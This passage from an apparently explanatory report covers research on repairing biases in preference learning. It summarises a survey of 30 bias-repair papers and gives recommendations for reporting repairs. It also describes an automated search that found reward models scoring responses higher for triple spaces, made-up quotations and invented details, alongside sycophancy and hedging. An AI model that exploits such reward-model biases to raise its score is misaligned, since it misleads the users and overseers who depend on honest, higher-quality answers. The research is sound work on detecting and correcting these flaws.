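Lamparth and colleagues then surveyed 30 published works on reducing bias in preference learning and found none that reports enough to certify success. Five show the true reward falling in at least one setting, and for two of these, projection and calibration, the evidence is the re-test above. Another 12 measure an improvement in the optimised policy but don't track a stated list of other spurious features. The remaining 13 don't measure the true reward of an optimised policy. None of the 30 measures an optimised policy's confidence, although a length penalty discourages hedging and so probably affects it.

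The 30 repairs may still have worked. The standard comes from the survey itself, so earlier researchers had no reason to meet it. Twelve of the repairs improved the policy, which is useful in practice, but a second bias could have worsened even as the policy improved overall.

For anyone publishing a repair, Lamparth and colleagues recommend the following:

- Optimise a policy against both the original and the repaired score, by best-of-N or a short training run, and report the change in true reward and in at least length, confidence and sycophancy.
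- Repeat this with two or more reference policies from different model families.
- Report the standard deviation of the scores before and after the repair.
- Fit the repair to differences between responses to the same prompt, and compare repairs fitted to different audit data, such as human and machine preferences.
- If the true reward doesn't rise, try removing only part of the feature's contribution.

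In the last case, a partial repair that raises the true reward shows that the full repair went too far. If no partial repair helps, they infer that the feature was informative about quality. But one of their own examples shows that this inference can fail. In it, length is purely spurious but correlates with quality in the reference policy's responses, so every reduction in the reward for length lowers quality.

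They also advise benchmark developers against simply adding more fixed pairs, such as a set for flattery alongside the set for length, because the theorem applies to the enlarged benchmark too.

Automated searches can help fill the list of features. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, search for biases and measure each one by its average effect on the score in counterfactual pairs. According to Lamparth and colleagues, this search covered the Skywork reward model used in their length-penalty experiment. Of 17 candidate attributes, 10 raised the reward model's score even though a strong language-model judge rated responses with them as worse. These included triple spaces between words and a made-up quotation from a named official. Invented supporting details raised the score by about 2.5 points. These figures come from fixed pairs, and Wang and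 colleagues caution that a policy may not learn every bias in its reward model. A developer would therefore have to measure each attribute again in the optimised policy's responses.
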